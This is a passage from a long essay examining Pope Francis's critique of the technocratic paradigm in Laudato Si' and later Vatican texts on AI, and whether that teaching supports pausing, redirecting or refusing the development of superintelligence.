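# Laudato Si's critique of the technocratic paradigm and the case for refusing superintelligence

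## The documents, their authority and what superintelligence means

*Laudato Si'* is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, that Pope Francis published in 2015 on the care of the environment. Besides discussing pollution, climate and poverty, it criticizes a way of thinking about technology that Francis called the technocratic paradigm, in which people judge everything, including what is worth doing at all, by technical control, efficiency and profit. Francis extended the criticism to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Two Vatican departments issued a long note on AI in January 2025, and Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of an encyclical in May 2026.

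Many AI researchers hope to build systems that match human intelligence in all areas, and some expect to go further, to superintelligence. Does the critique give anyone a reason to refuse superintelligence, or only to steer it, slow it down or attach conditions to it? The answer depends on what the popes and their offices wrote, how much weight each text carries, and what "superintelligence" and "refusing" mean.

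### Four documents

All four texts belong to Catholic social doctrine, the body of teaching on society, economy and politics that began with *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical of 1891. The *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (Vatican, 2006) describes this teaching as building up gradually as the Church interprets events. Popes therefore tend to add to what their predecessors wrote, and readers have to treat the texts as a series.

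Francis placed *Laudato Si'* in that series and addressed it to everyone on the planet, Catholic or not. He wanted to persuade them to protect the environment and deal with the deeper causes of the damage. As a precedent, he cited *Pacem in Terris*, the encyclical on peace that John XXIII wrote when the world was close to nuclear war. Near the beginning, Francis listed the critique of "forms of power derived from technology" among the themes that would return throughout the letter.

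Eight years later, he judged the world's response inadequate. In *Laudate Deum* (Francis, 2023), a shorter text on the climate crisis dated 4 October 2023, he set out to "clarify and complete" the earlier letter. In one chapter he returned to the technocratic paradigm and named AI as part of its new advance.

Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova*, which is dated 28 January 2025. It distinguishes human intelligence from artificial intelligence and offers guidelines for keeping the development and use of AI compatible with human dignity. The dicasteries wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped others would read it too.

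*Magnifica Humanitas* is Leo XIV's first encyclical. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Holy See released it on 25 May (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Vatican, 2026). According to the summary on the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page, the encyclical aims to make the dignity of the person the criterion for technical progress, so that progress remains an instrument.

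Besides these four documents, the popes have addressed AI in lesser texts. Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI and spoke about it to the G7 on 14 June that year. Leo has returned to the subject in speeches since his encyclical.

### How much each kind of text weighs

Catholics call the teaching authority of the pope and the bishops the magisterium, and they do not owe all its teachings the same response. The standard account of what they owe is *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office. That office is now the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, one of the two dicasteries that issued *Antiqua et Nova*.

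The instruction sorts teachings by the assent they call for. When the Church solemnly declares that God has revealed something, Catholics must believe it as a matter of faith. When it proposes "in a definitive way" a truth closely connected with revelation, they must firmly accept and hold it. When a pope teaches without meaning to settle a matter definitively, he exercises what theologians call his ordinary magisterium, and Catholics owe the teaching a "religious submission of will and intellect", which must be more than outward compliance. Encyclicals ordinarily teach at this last level. The papal texts on technology are therefore not infallible definitions, but Catholics cannot treat them as mere opinion, because the Congregation expressly rejects the view that only infallible teaching obliges.

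Within the ordinary magisterium the form of a document gives a first indication of its weight:

- An encyclical is a letter from the pope himself and the most solemn form in which popes regularly teach. *Laudato Si'* and *Magnifica Humanitas* are encyclicals.
- An apostolic exhortation also comes from the pope. By convention it ranks somewhat lower, because its main business is to urge people to act on what the Church already teaches. *Laudate Deum* is one.
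- A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican office. If the pope expressly approves it, a document of the doctrinal office shares in his ordinary magisterium. Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication.
- A speech carries the least weight, since a pope gives a great many of them, to particular audiences and on particular occasions.

Catholic writers use these differences in authority. Health Progress, the journal of the Catholic Health Association of the United States, distinguishes an encyclical from an office document when it compares Francis's *Fratelli Tutti* with *Samaritanus Bonus*, a letter from the doctrinal office. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the Ecumenism.net website, treats Leo's encyclical as a real gain in authority over *Antiqua et Nova*, because AI is now the subject of a papal text rather than a departmental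 one. If the two documents ever conflicted, a Catholic would have good reason to follow the encyclical.

The ranking is rough, though. The Vatican's *Compendium* counts the annual messages for the World Day of Peace as additions to social doctrine, even though they look like occasional pieces. The Congregation also tells theologians to consider how insistently the Church repeats a teaching and in what terms it expresses it, as well as the type of document. A striking line in one papal address is therefore weak evidence of what the Church teaches about AI compared with a claim that appears in an encyclical, a note and several speeches.

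None of this obliges readers outside the Church, for whom the arguments have to succeed on their merits. Francis seems to have wanted them read that way, since he addressed *Laudato Si'* to people who do not recognise his authority.

### Principles and judgements about facts

A single document can contain claims of very different authority. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons by the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States, distinguishes universally binding moral principles from applications of those principles to particular circumstances. The principles include the immunity of non-combatants and the rule that force must be proportionate. When the bishops urged NATO to move towards a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, they were making a prudential judgement, meaning a judgement about what to do given the facts as they understood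 them. Because facts change and people of good will interpret them differently, the bishops held that such judgements are "not binding in conscience", though they asked Catholics to give them serious attention.

Another paragraph of the letter, reproduced in the USCCB's *Excerpts from The Challenge of Peace*, states the general rule that the Church's teaching authority has less force on technical solutions than on principles or ends. Two people can abhor the same injustice and sincerely disagree about how to end it.

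The Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith also concedes that some official interventions on practical questions may have had deficiencies, because bishops and their advisers did not always grasp a problem's full complexity. But it warns against inferring that the magisterium is habitually wrong in such matters. A Catholic may conclude that a pope has misjudged a factual question, but only after taking his reasons seriously.

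*Laudate Deum* makes both kinds of claim within a few pages. Francis reports that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 423 parts per million in June 2023, a measurement that instruments could correct. He later states a moral principle, "Not every increase in power represents progress for humanity", which can't be checked that way. His remark that AI starts from the notion of a human being without limits is harder to classify, because it is partly a moral criticism and partly a description of what the people who build AI believe. Someone who knows those people well might dispute the description while sharing the moral concern.

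Any Catholic argument against superintelligence will likewise combine moral principles with predictions. "No one may expose all of humanity to an irreversible catastrophe for the sake of profit" is a principle, but "Building superintelligence would expose humanity to such a catastrophe" is a judgement about machines that do not yet exist, and experts are divided on it. A Catholic who accepts the principle and doubts the prediction is not dissenting from Church teaching, and papal authority cannot make the prediction true. Nor can papal authority support a Catholic's confidence that the machines will be safe, because that is also a prediction. Any assessment of these arguments therefore has to go premise by premise and identify which premises are moral and which are predictions.

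### What superintelligence means

Superintelligence here means an AI system that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would produce better proofs, diagnoses, plans, software and arguments than people do, whether or not it understood or experienced anything.

*Antiqua et Nova* calls systems "narrow AI" when they handle specific and limited functions, such as translating languages, classifying images or predicting the path of a storm. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a single system that could work across all cognitive domains and perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Superintelligence would be both general and superhuman. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman but narrow, while a machine that could do any desk job about as well as a competent person would be general but not superhuman.

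The Vatican's note is slightly inconsistent about the boundary between AGI and superintelligence. Early on, the two dicasteries treat superintelligence as a state that AGI might one day reach by surpassing human intellectual capacities. Near the end, they describe AGI itself as a hypothetical AI that would "match or surpass" human intelligence. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for a ban, because a prohibition on systems that surpass people would still allow systems that only match them.

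The difference in vocabulary reflects a larger one about what intelligence is. The dicasteries hold that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". On their account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body included, and involves moral and religious sensibility as well as problem-solving. A believer can accept all of that and still think superintelligence is possible in the sense used here, since the definition covers only what a system can do. Even if machines cannot think, they could still surpass people at the tasks involved in running laboratories, companies and armies.

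Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. The note's description of narrow tools fits them badly, since a single system can translate, write software and answer questions on almost any subject. That breadth does not make them superintelligent, because a superintelligent system would have to outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### Five ways to respond

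People who object to a technology often say they want to "stop" it, which can mean several demands. Suppose a company offers to build a waste incinerator at the edge of a small town. The council could give at least five answers besides a plain yes.

| Response | What the council decides | When building may begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirection: accept the technology but change its purpose, design, ownership or oversight | The town will have an incinerator, but a smaller one that it owns itself and uses to heat homes | As soon as the plans change |
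| Pause: halt or slow the work for a limited time | All work stops for a year | When the year is up |
| Conditional ban: prohibit it until stated conditions hold | No incinerator until independent tests show that the fumes are harmless | When the tests succeed, however long that takes |
| Refusal: decide that it should not be built, whatever its use | No incinerator, whether for household rubbish, hospital waste or heating | Only if the council reverses its decision |
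| Permanent renunciation: decide never to build it | No incinerator ever, even if someone proves the fumes harmless | Never |

The answers overlap, since a conditional ban and a permanent renunciation are both refusals that specify how long they last. Each forbids building for any use while it is in force. A pause differs from both because work is expected to resume. An acceptance can also be conditional. In *The Challenge of Peace*, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditional moral acceptance" as a stage on the way to disarmament. That kind of acceptance lets the activity continue unless the conditions fail, whereas a conditional ban puts the burden of proof on the builder, because work cannot start until someone shows that the conditions hold.

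Each answer also needs a different kind of reason. If the council worries only about the fumes, it has grounds for a pause or a conditional ban, but only until the tests come back clean. If it worries about who profits, it has grounds for redirection, since the town could own the plant. To renounce incinerators for good, the council would need an objection that would still apply if the tests were clean and the town owned the plant, such as that a town which can burn everything will never learn to waste less.

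The same holds for superintelligence. Proof of safety would remove the objection that it is dangerous, and different owners might remove the objection that a few companies would control it. Only an objection to having such a system at all, even a safe and well-governed one, could support permanent renunciation. Francis's critique is mainly about how people think and choose, so it is not obvious what it implies about a particular machine or which of the five responses it supports.

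## The technocratic paradigm in Laudato Si'

Francis sets out his critique of the technocratic paradigm in the third chapter of *Laudato Si'*, mostly in paragraphs 101 to 123. He describes it from several sides rather than defining it in a single sentence, so the reader has to put the concept together.

*Deconstruir el paradigma tecnocrático* (Martínez-Carbonell López, 2022) traces the word "paradigm" to a Greek term for beliefs that both sides in a dispute share and so never need to state. People rarely think of such beliefs as opinions. Francis says something similar about economics in paragraph 109, where he observes that hardly anyone still dares to defend certain theories about the market, yet many people support them by what they do. The paradigm he criticises is therefore a habit that shows in people's decisions, and they can have it while sincerely denying it.

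### The parts of the concept

Francis begins with gratitude for technology, praising medicine, engineering and communications in paragraphs 102 and 103, along with household appliances, bridges and the beauty of aircraft. In paragraph 104 he observes that modern technology has given tremendous power to the people with the knowledge and money to use it, and that nothing ensures they will use that power wisely.

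In paragraph 106, Francis describes what he calls the basic problem. A subject, which could be one engineer or a whole society, uses rational procedures to gain control over an object, treating it as formless and open to any use. People have always altered nature, Francis says, but for a long time they respected what things themselves made possible. A farmer who grows rice because the field floods every spring works in that older way. A farmer with the newer attitude might treat the same field as just an area to drain and plant with whatever crop pays best. Francis thinks this attitude makes it easy to believe in unlimited growth, a belief that rests on the falsehood that the earth's goods will never run out.

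In paragraph 105, Francis rejects the assumption that every increase in power is an increase in progress, because technology has developed immensely while responsibility, values and conscience have not kept up. He seems to regard this assumption as central to the paradigm. Summarising the paradigm in *Laudate Deum*, he wrote that "deep down" it consists in thinking as if goodness and truth flowed automatically from technological and economic power, a passage Gascoigne quotes in *Pope Francis’ Critique of the ‘Technocratic Paradigm’*. He presented the belief in unlimited growth as a consequence of this thinking.

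People who think this way also lose sight of what their tools are for. Francis writes in paragraph 105 that the only norms for power then come from "alleged necessity, from either utility or security", and in 108 that people can now hardly use technology without being dominated by its internal logic. Suppose a school installs software to record absences so that teachers can ring the families of children who stay away. A few years later, though no one decided on the change, the head teacher is judging staff by the attendance figures, and the teachers spend their time correcting records instead of ringing families.

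In paragraph 107, Francis denies that technological products are neutral. He says they create a framework that conditions how people live, and that it does so along lines that suit powerful groups. The first claim is hard to dispute. Once most families own cars, for example, shops move to the edge of town, and people without cars have to live with the result. To support the second, a critic would need to show product by product that the new arrangement suits the powerful. Neither claim implies that the products are bad. In paragraph 114, Francis repeats that science and technology are not neutral, and explains that various intentions and possibilities are in play from beginning to end and can take distinct shapes. This suggests that other people could have built the same technology differently.

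In paragraph 109, Francis extends the critique to economics and politics, though nearly all of the paragraph concerns economics. He objects to finance that overwhelms the real economy, to people for whom maximising profit is enough, and to the hope that market growth alone will end hunger. He draws the fairly moderate conclusion that the market "by itself" cannot guarantee that people develop fully or that society includes everyone.

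Paragraph 110 helps explain why the habit lasts. Specialized knowledge is useful for concrete applications, but specialists easily lose sight of how things fit together. Problems such as poverty and environmental damage span several fields, so no single specialism can solve them. Francis concludes in paragraph 111 that a separate technical remedy for each environmental problem would hide the deeper trouble.

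In paragraphs 115 to 123, Francis describes how the paradigm affects the way people regard one another. He argues that someone who sees nature as raw material will in time see human beings that way too. He links forced labour, the abandonment of the elderly and the sale of poor people's organs to a "use and throw away" logic, in which everything is irrelevant unless it serves one's own immediate interests. He also warns in 123 that laws will not be enough to protect the environment when the culture is corrupt, because people will treat them as obstacles to get round. By the same reasoning, a statute against superintelligence would not be enough while the people subject to it still believed that more power is always progress. Such a statute could still be useful, since Francis insists in 112 that people have the freedom to limit and direct technology, and says in 114 that they need to slow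 down.

### What Francis took from Guardini

Much of this vocabulary comes from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), a Catholic theologian who wrote in German. According to Catholic World Report's *“Laudato Si'” and Romano Guardini*, Jorge Mario Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, went to Germany in 1986 to begin a doctorate on Guardini, which he never finished. Singbo (2020), in *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul*, counts eight references to Guardini in the encyclical. All eight are to *The End of the Modern World* (1950), and none to its 1951 sequel, *Power and Responsibility*.

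Francis took from Guardini's earlier book the ideas that people wrongly equate power with progress, that nobody has trained them to use power well, and that the technological mind sees nature as "a cold body of facts" (paragraph 115). Writing soon after the Second World War, Guardini thought that human power over things and people had grown monstrously, while the sense of responsibility and strength of character needed to use it had not. According to Singbo, his remedy was "power over power", meaning that people would learn to govern their own power and set limits on it.

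In *Power and Responsibility*, Guardini makes a point that Francis could have used more. According to *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini*, a study of that book and some of his other works, Guardini held that someone is always responsible for an exercise of power, even when affairs are so disordered that no one can identify the person. If nobody says "I" or "we" when asked who did something, the act starts to look like a natural event. Francis comes close to that mistake in paragraph 108, where he writes that technology "tends to absorb everything into its ironclad logic", as if technology itself were acting. In paragraph 112, however, he says that people are free to direct it.

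Francis also changed what he borrowed. The name "technocratic paradigm" is his own, as Martínez-Carbonell López notes, though earlier popes had discussed much the same thing under other names. Paul VI called it a new positivism. Francis gave economics a much larger place, too. In paragraph 108 he quotes Guardini's statement that the motive behind technology is power, rather than profit or human well-being. In paragraph 109 he writes that the economy accepts every advance in technology "with a view to profit". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless profit is treated as one form of power, which Francis does not suggest.

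Francis also softens Guardini's tone. He quotes only part of Guardini's passage about the technological mind; Catholic Education Resource Center's *Romano Guardini The End of the Modern World* prints more of it. Guardini goes on to say that man's relations with nature have reached a final crisis, in which man will either turn his mastery to good, which would be an immense accomplishment, or come to an end himself. Francis leaves this out and uses a milder image, in paragraph 102, of humanity at a crossroads.

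Guardini, whom Francis quotes by name, wanted people to govern the power of technology rather than renounce it. According to INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science, he held that people should not hinder technique, because it is humanity that must develop. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Guardini on the Loss of the Old Plane*, he wrote that only "a new human attitude" could master the forces that technology had unleashed. Singbo pairs him with the French Protestant Jacques Ellul, who went further and defended "nonpower", which means choosing not to do something one is able to do, but Singbo finds only an implicit debt to Ellul in Francis. Although Guardini preferred governing power, his position leaves room for refusing a particular technology, because a person who can set boundaries for power can also decide that some power is not worth having.

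### What the paradigm is not

Francis praises technology at length, so the paradigm cannot be technology itself. In paragraph 112 he gives examples of people who have used technology to free themselves from the paradigm. Small producers form cooperatives and adopt less polluting methods. Others direct technology mainly at people's concrete problems and help them live with more dignity and less suffering.

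The name "technocratic paradigm" can also mislead English readers, who usually take "technocracy" to mean government by engineers, economists or other experts. Francis is describing a way of thinking, which people can share whether or not they are experts. A parliament with no experts would be thinking this way if it judged every proposal by what it adds to output, while a panel of doctors that spent its meetings asking what a treatment is for would not. Francis does criticise specialisation, but his answer in paragraph 110 is to draw on more kinds of knowledge, including philosophy and social ethics.

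The technocratic paradigm in Laudato Si' is closely related to capitalism, and Francis criticises markets in paragraphs 109 and 123, but the paradigm is broader. In paragraph 104, he names Nazism and Communism as regimes that used technology to kill millions of people. A state factory that maximises output regardless of the damage to a river fits the paradigm as much as a private factory that does the same for profit.

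Science is the hardest to separate from the technocratic paradigm because Francis says in 106 that the scientific and experimental method "in itself is already a technique of possession, mastery and transformation". Read alone, that clause makes every laboratory part of the problem. In 107 he is more careful and objects to taking the method and aims of science and technology as a model for the whole of life. On this account, a chemist who isolates a compound to measure it does nothing wrong unless she concludes that whatever she cannot measure does not matter. Hanby (2015), in *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm*, reads the clause in 106 literally and locates the drive to control in experimental reason itself, but most of the encyclical's chapter does not depend on so strong a claim.

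### Three cases

The technocratic paradigm that Francis criticizes is a way of reasoning, and bad reasoning can lead to a harmless product. Francis also cares about the effects of technologies, which are a common basis for judging them. Millennial's *How to Understand Pope Francis’ Critique of Technocratic Thinking* (2023) places vaccines at one end of a scale of effects and atom bombs at the other. Phones fall in between, since they keep distant friends in touch but distract parents from their children.

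Francis gives no procedure for telling whether a decision belongs to the paradigm. Leo XIV later came closer to giving one in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He describes the paradigm as the tendency to let "the logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape decisions, in a passage reproduced by OnePeterFive, a traditionalist Catholic website. The word "alone" suggests asking about any decision whether some other reason could have changed it. That question is a reconstruction from the two encyclicals, and neither pope states it as a rule.

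A hospital buys software that marks possible tumours on scans, and a radiologist checks each mark. The software treats the patient's body as an object and looks only for what it can measure, so it fits the description of subject and object in paragraph 106. That alone does not place it within the technocratic paradigm, because the same test would include all of modern medicine, for which Francis gives thanks in paragraph 102. The hospital uses the software to find cancers early and would drop it if patients did worse. Because concern for patients could change the hospital's decision, the tool falls outside the paradigm. It would fall inside if managers began to value it only for the number of scans per hour and kept it after radiologists reported that they were missing things. The remedy would then be redirection, meaning a change in how the hospital uses the software.

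More of the concept applies to an automated credit score. A lender uses a program to turn each applicant's financial records into a number, and refuses everyone below a cut-off. The lender knows applicants only as data and chooses the cut-off for profit. The score is not a neutral product either, because people who need a good one will arrange their lives to get it, perhaps by borrowing money they don't need. Singbo counts sorting people into categories that are supposed to predict their behaviour as one form of the paradigm. Guardini's worry about anonymous power also applies, because a refused applicant who asks who made the decision may be told only that the system did.

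An honestly designed credit score might treat a poor applicant better than a branch manager who lends on instinct and may favour people who resemble him. Whether credit scoring fits the definition therefore depends on what the lender does when the score is wrong. A widow may have no credit history because every account was in her husband's name. If an employee has the authority and the time to look at her circumstances and lend to her anyway, a reason other than profit can still count. If the score is final, the case fits the definition well. Unlike the hospital, a lender does not exist for the good of the person, so that purpose has to come from outside, through law, professional standards or ownership.

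**A race for the most capable model.** Several companies train ever larger AI systems, and each says it cannot slow down because the others will not. This example fits the technocratic paradigm most closely of the three. The companies measure success by capability and treat more of it as progress before anyone has settled what it is for. They argue mainly from necessity, and Francis objects in paragraph 105 to power that takes its norms from "alleged necessity". His question in paragraph 104 about who will end up holding all this power also applies directly.

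Even so, a company in the race might sincerely want to cure diseases. To find out whether that aim governs its decisions, one would ask what could make it stop. If it has postponed a profitable release because of a danger to the public, or would give up its lead for a cure that a smaller system could find, its decisions are not governed by power alone. But if it sets all such concerns aside whenever a rival announces something, the paradigm describes it accurately, whatever its staff believe.

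However, the definition applies much more clearly to the race to build superintelligence than to the model itself. An equally capable system, built slowly by people who had thought about its purpose and were willing to abandon it, might not meet the definition at all. So far, the critique supports a pause or a change in who builds the systems and why. Extending it to refusing superintelligence altogether requires showing either that people could build such a system only by thinking in this way, or that its mere existence would reshape society as badly as the reasoning behind it.

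### The charge of anti-modernism

R. R. Reno, editor of the American religious magazine First Things, attacked the encyclical when it appeared. In the magazine's *The Return of Catholic Anti-Modernism*, he called it perhaps the most anti-modern encyclical since the *Syllabus of Errors*, Pius IX's 1864 list of condemned propositions. The last proposition condemned, according to R Street Institute's *Let’s listen to the pope on climate*, was that a pope could and should come to terms with progress, liberalism and modern civilisation.

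Reno argues that Francis traces the crisis to people's failure to acknowledge God as Creator. Since modernity is the age that has forgotten God, Francis reaches the same conclusion as Pius IX, that modernity is unacceptable. Reno also points to the clause about the experimental method and finds no hint in the encyclical that a modern scientist might contemplate or savour the truths of nature. He grants that Francis values medicines and finds beauty in aeroplanes, but thinks this praise does little to make the encyclical less bleak. His most practical objection is that Francis denounces but offers no natural-law framework to guide the proper development of technology. If global warming is a grave threat, Reno adds, humanity will need the science and the economic strength that modernity produced.

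M. Anthony Mills answered him in The New Atlantis' *Is Pope Francis Anti-Modern?* by distinguishing modernity, the historical period of experimental science, market economies and constitutional governments, from modernism, a family of philosophies about that period. Mills argues that Francis accepts modernity but rejects one of these philosophies, which Mills traces to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to conquer nature "for the relief of man's estate". This philosophy and science can exist without each other, Mills argues, because people exploited nature long before modern science existed. The Romans deforested large parts of the Mediterranean, and loggers reduced the cedar forests of Lebanon to desert. He adds that some great modern scientists studied nature to understand it.

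Mills reads Francis more accurately than Reno, whose reading makes the gratitude in paragraphs 102 and 103 almost pointless. But Mills's examples weaken the contrast Francis draws in paragraph 106 between the present and a long past in which people received what nature allowed. The Roman woodcutters do not seem to have received the forests in that spirit. If the urge to master nature is ancient, modern technology has made it more dangerous but did not create it.

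Reno's complaint about guidance is harder to answer from these paragraphs. In them, Francis diagnoses the problem and calls for a "bold cultural revolution" (114), but he gives few criteria for judging a given machine. He does offer practical advice on particular technologies elsewhere in the encyclical.

### Technology and the poor

The ecomodernists, environmental writers and scientists who look to technology and growth to protect nature, objected on behalf of the poor. Eighteen of them had published *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* in April 2015, two months before the encyclical came out. In *A Pope Against Progress*, Lynas, Nordhaus and Shellenberger (2015) contrasted the two texts. They wrote that Francis attributes environmental damage to greed and irresponsibility, while ecomodernists see it as the unintended result of people trying to improve their lives.

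Coal was their main example. It warms the climate, but it also frees families from burning wood, whose smoke they blamed for four million deaths in the previous year. They argued that poor countries need to use more energy to escape poverty, and that countries start replacing coal with gas, solar, wind and nuclear power as they grow richer. Halting growth would therefore keep people poor and delay cleaner technologies. The three wanted strong governments, social safety nets and public research spending, not unregulated markets. Shellenberger was sharper on Twitter, where he wished the Pope would visit the Congo to see life without progress. Montgomery (2016) similarly argued that the encyclical's proposals would raise energy prices, which hurts the poor most.

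Francis says in paragraph 102 that technology has remedied countless evils, so Lynas and colleagues were wrong to write that he rejects the prospect of innovation doing anything more than creating "ever-greater problems". In Breakthrough Journal's *Modern Pope*, the theologian Sally Vance-Trembath defended him as bringing the Church into conversation with the modern world, but she agreed with part of the criticism. She thinks he too often fails to acknowledge how much suffering medicine, hygiene and better food production have prevented, and forgets that governments, scientists and humanitarians developed many of these things for the public good. She points out that the first people to build dams and save seed weren't acting out of greed.

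That damages Francis's account of motives more than it damages the concept. Someone who builds a power station so that families can stop breathing smoke is pursuing an end other than control or profit, and by the test above has not adopted the paradigm. The ecomodernists likewise defend growth by what it does for people. They would adopt the paradigm only if they still wanted growth after it stopped helping anyone.

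Their argument implies that any case for refusing a technology must count what the poor would lose. ITIF made the same argument after Leo's encyclical, writing in *Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism* that without productivity growth "we would all be paupers and peasants". If superintelligence could end poverty sooner, deciding not to build it would harm the people who stayed poor longer as a result.

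### Whether anyone could test the concept

Another complaint is that the concept is too broad. Policy Options' *How many solar panels does the Pope have* (2015) objected to an "almost blanket rejection" of the free market and technological progress, and quoted paragraph 109 as evidence. The complaint has some merit. Francis connects the paradigm with environmental damage, anxiety, the loss of community and, in paragraph 113, drab apartment blocks. He says in paragraph 111 that even the best ecological initiatives can be caught in the same logic. If both a coal mine and a solar farm can serve as examples of the paradigm, a critic may fairly ask what would count as evidence against him.

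Francis names exceptions to the technocratic paradigm, such as the cooperatives in paragraph 112, so the concept does not cover everything people do with machines. It is also a tool for interpreting conduct, like "bureaucracy" or "consumerism", and a single experiment can't refute a concept of that kind. People keep it if it distinguishes cases that differ in ways they care about. For example, it can distinguish two lenders with identical credit-scoring software if only one lets employees overrule the score, and an auditor could find out which one does. For an AI company, the evidence of whether the paradigm applies would be in its budgets, internal messages and record of giving up profitable plans.

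Francis's causal claim in paragraph 107 is weaker. He says that "many problems of today's world" stem from the habit of taking science and technology as the model for everything. To test that, a historian would have to compare societies that had this habit with similar ones that lacked it, and the deforestation of the Mediterranean suggests that people can do great damage without it. An argument about superintelligence doesn't need this historical claim if it relies on the narrower claim that particular people are letting control, efficiency or profit determine whether they build it.

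## How Catholic teaching decides to accept, redirect or refuse a technology

In *Laudato Si'*, Francis judges two technologies in some detail, genetically modified crops and fossil fuels, and reaches quite different verdicts. Elsewhere, he and the Vatican's doctrinal office refused two others, nuclear weapons and human cloning. These judgments count against Reno's complaint that Francis denounces modern technology without offering a framework to guide it. But the Vatican has published no general test for refusing a technology, so any test has to come from comparing the reasons given in each case.

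### Approval first

Catholic teaching on technology starts from approval. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, argues in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress* (2017) that over two thousand years the Church has become mostly optimistic about technology, though it lacks that reputation today. *The Vatican Is Wooing Silicon Valley* (Samuel and McKenna, 2018) quotes him as saying that the Church has felt it must say no to more things as people have become more powerful.

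Francis also begins with approval. In paragraph 102 he gives thanks for medicine and engineering, and says that changing nature for useful purposes has distinguished the human family from the beginning. In 131 he says that just as nobody can stop an artist from creating, nobody should prevent gifted scientists from using their talents to serve others. On this view, whoever wants to stop a technology must give a reason. But when a project threatens serious and irreversible harm, Francis puts the burden of proof on the builder.

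The freedom to "limit and direct" technology in paragraph 112 includes more than redirecting it, because limiting a technology can mean leaving part of it unbuilt. The call to slow down in paragraph 114 is vaguer. Francis says that nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age, and he wants people to keep the sustainable progress they have made while recovering lost values. The passage could support a pause, but he doesn't say what should follow it.

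Laudato Si' comes closest to setting out a procedure in paragraphs 184 to 187. Before approving a venture, people should compare the risks and benefits of the alternatives and ask what it will accomplish, for whom, and who will pay the costs. They may then modify the project, consider other proposals or decide not to proceed. Refusing a single project is therefore a normal result of review, though refusing a whole kind of technology is a bigger step.

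### Modified crops and fossil fuels

Francis discusses the genetic modification of plants and animals in paragraphs 130 to 136 but declines to give a general verdict. In 133 he says that the techniques vary too much for one, and that the risks can come from applying a technique badly or too widely, not only from the technique itself. He points out that mutations happen in nature, that people have long crossbred species, and that work on modified cereals began when scientists observed bacteria altering plant genomes unaided, but modern techniques make such changes faster.

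Francis therefore does not object to genetic modification as such. In paragraph 134 he concedes that there is no conclusive proof that modified cereals harm human beings, and that in some regions the crops have brought economic growth which helped to solve problems. His concerns are mostly about the crops' economic and social effects. Land passes to a few owners, small producers lose their livelihoods and move to poor settlements around the cities, and a handful of companies come to control the supply of seed. If companies sold infertile seeds, farmers would have to keep buying from them. A government could deal with much of this through land and competition law and still allow the crops. His other complaint, that expanding these crops destroys complex ecosystems, would be harder to address that way.

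In paragraph 135 of Laudato Si', Francis calls for more money for independent research and a broad public debate that includes farmers, consumers and people who live near fumigated fields. This approach redirects the use of genetically modified crops, with decisions made crop by crop, but the passage doesn't rule out a country refusing a particular crop.

He is much firmer about fossil fuels. In paragraph 165 he writes that technology based on them, especially coal, "needs to be progressively replaced without delay". "Progressively" and "without delay" are slightly in tension, but he explains that until renewable energy is widely accessible, people may legitimately choose the less harmful alternative or a short-term solution. In paragraph 180 he allows transitional technologies on condition that countries gradually accept binding commitments. A government would satisfy him if it built a gas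 plant in order to close a coal plant, under a binding schedule for ending both, but not if it had no intention of ever closing the gas plant.

Francis calls for fossil fuels to be phased out, but accepts that people may use them while substitutes are developed. He also lets poor countries put the elimination of extreme poverty first, and says in paragraph 172 that they need help from countries that grew rich by polluting. The ecomodernists accused him of ignoring how coal helps the poor, but their views on this point were closer to his than they thought.

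### Human cloning

In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction on bioethics, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith calls human cloning "intrinsically illicit" (paragraph 28), meaning that the act is wrong whatever its purpose or results. The Congregation objects that cloning would create a human being with no connection to the mutual self-giving of a married couple. It adds in paragraph 29 that a cloned child would have a genetic identity chosen by someone else, which it describes as a form of biological slavery. It considers cloning for medical research even worse, because the researcher creates an embryo in order to destroy it.

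Readers who do not share the Church's view of sex, marriage or the embryo will find some of these reasons unpersuasive. The claim about a chosen identity is more likely to persuade them. The form of the argument matters more here than its success, because an argument that does not depend on the technology being dangerous cannot be answered by a safety test.

In paragraph 26 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith reasons differently about gene therapy. Somatic cell therapy treats cells other than reproductive ones, so it affects only the patient. The Congregation accepts it in principle if the patient consents and the risk is not out of proportion to the disease. Germ-line therapy alters reproductive cells, so the changes pass to the patient's descendants. The Congregation bans it conditionally, calling it illicit "in its current state" because the risks are considerable and not yet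 fully controllable, and the therapy could harm the offspring. Treating embryos raises a further objection that better technique would not remove, because it involves in vitro fertilization, which the Church already rejects.

Catholic teaching can refuse a method and still support its purpose. The Congregation encouraged research on adult stem cells, which scientists can obtain without destroying embryos and which it believed had given better results. But it held that destroying embryos would be wrong even if the cures worked and no other source of cells existed.

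### Nuclear weapons

Popes at first tolerated nuclear weapons and later condemned them. The Second Vatican Council said in *Gaudium et Spes*, its 1965 document on the Church in the modern world, that deterrence gave "peace of a sort". *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* explains that the Council did not regard deterrence as a true path to peace.

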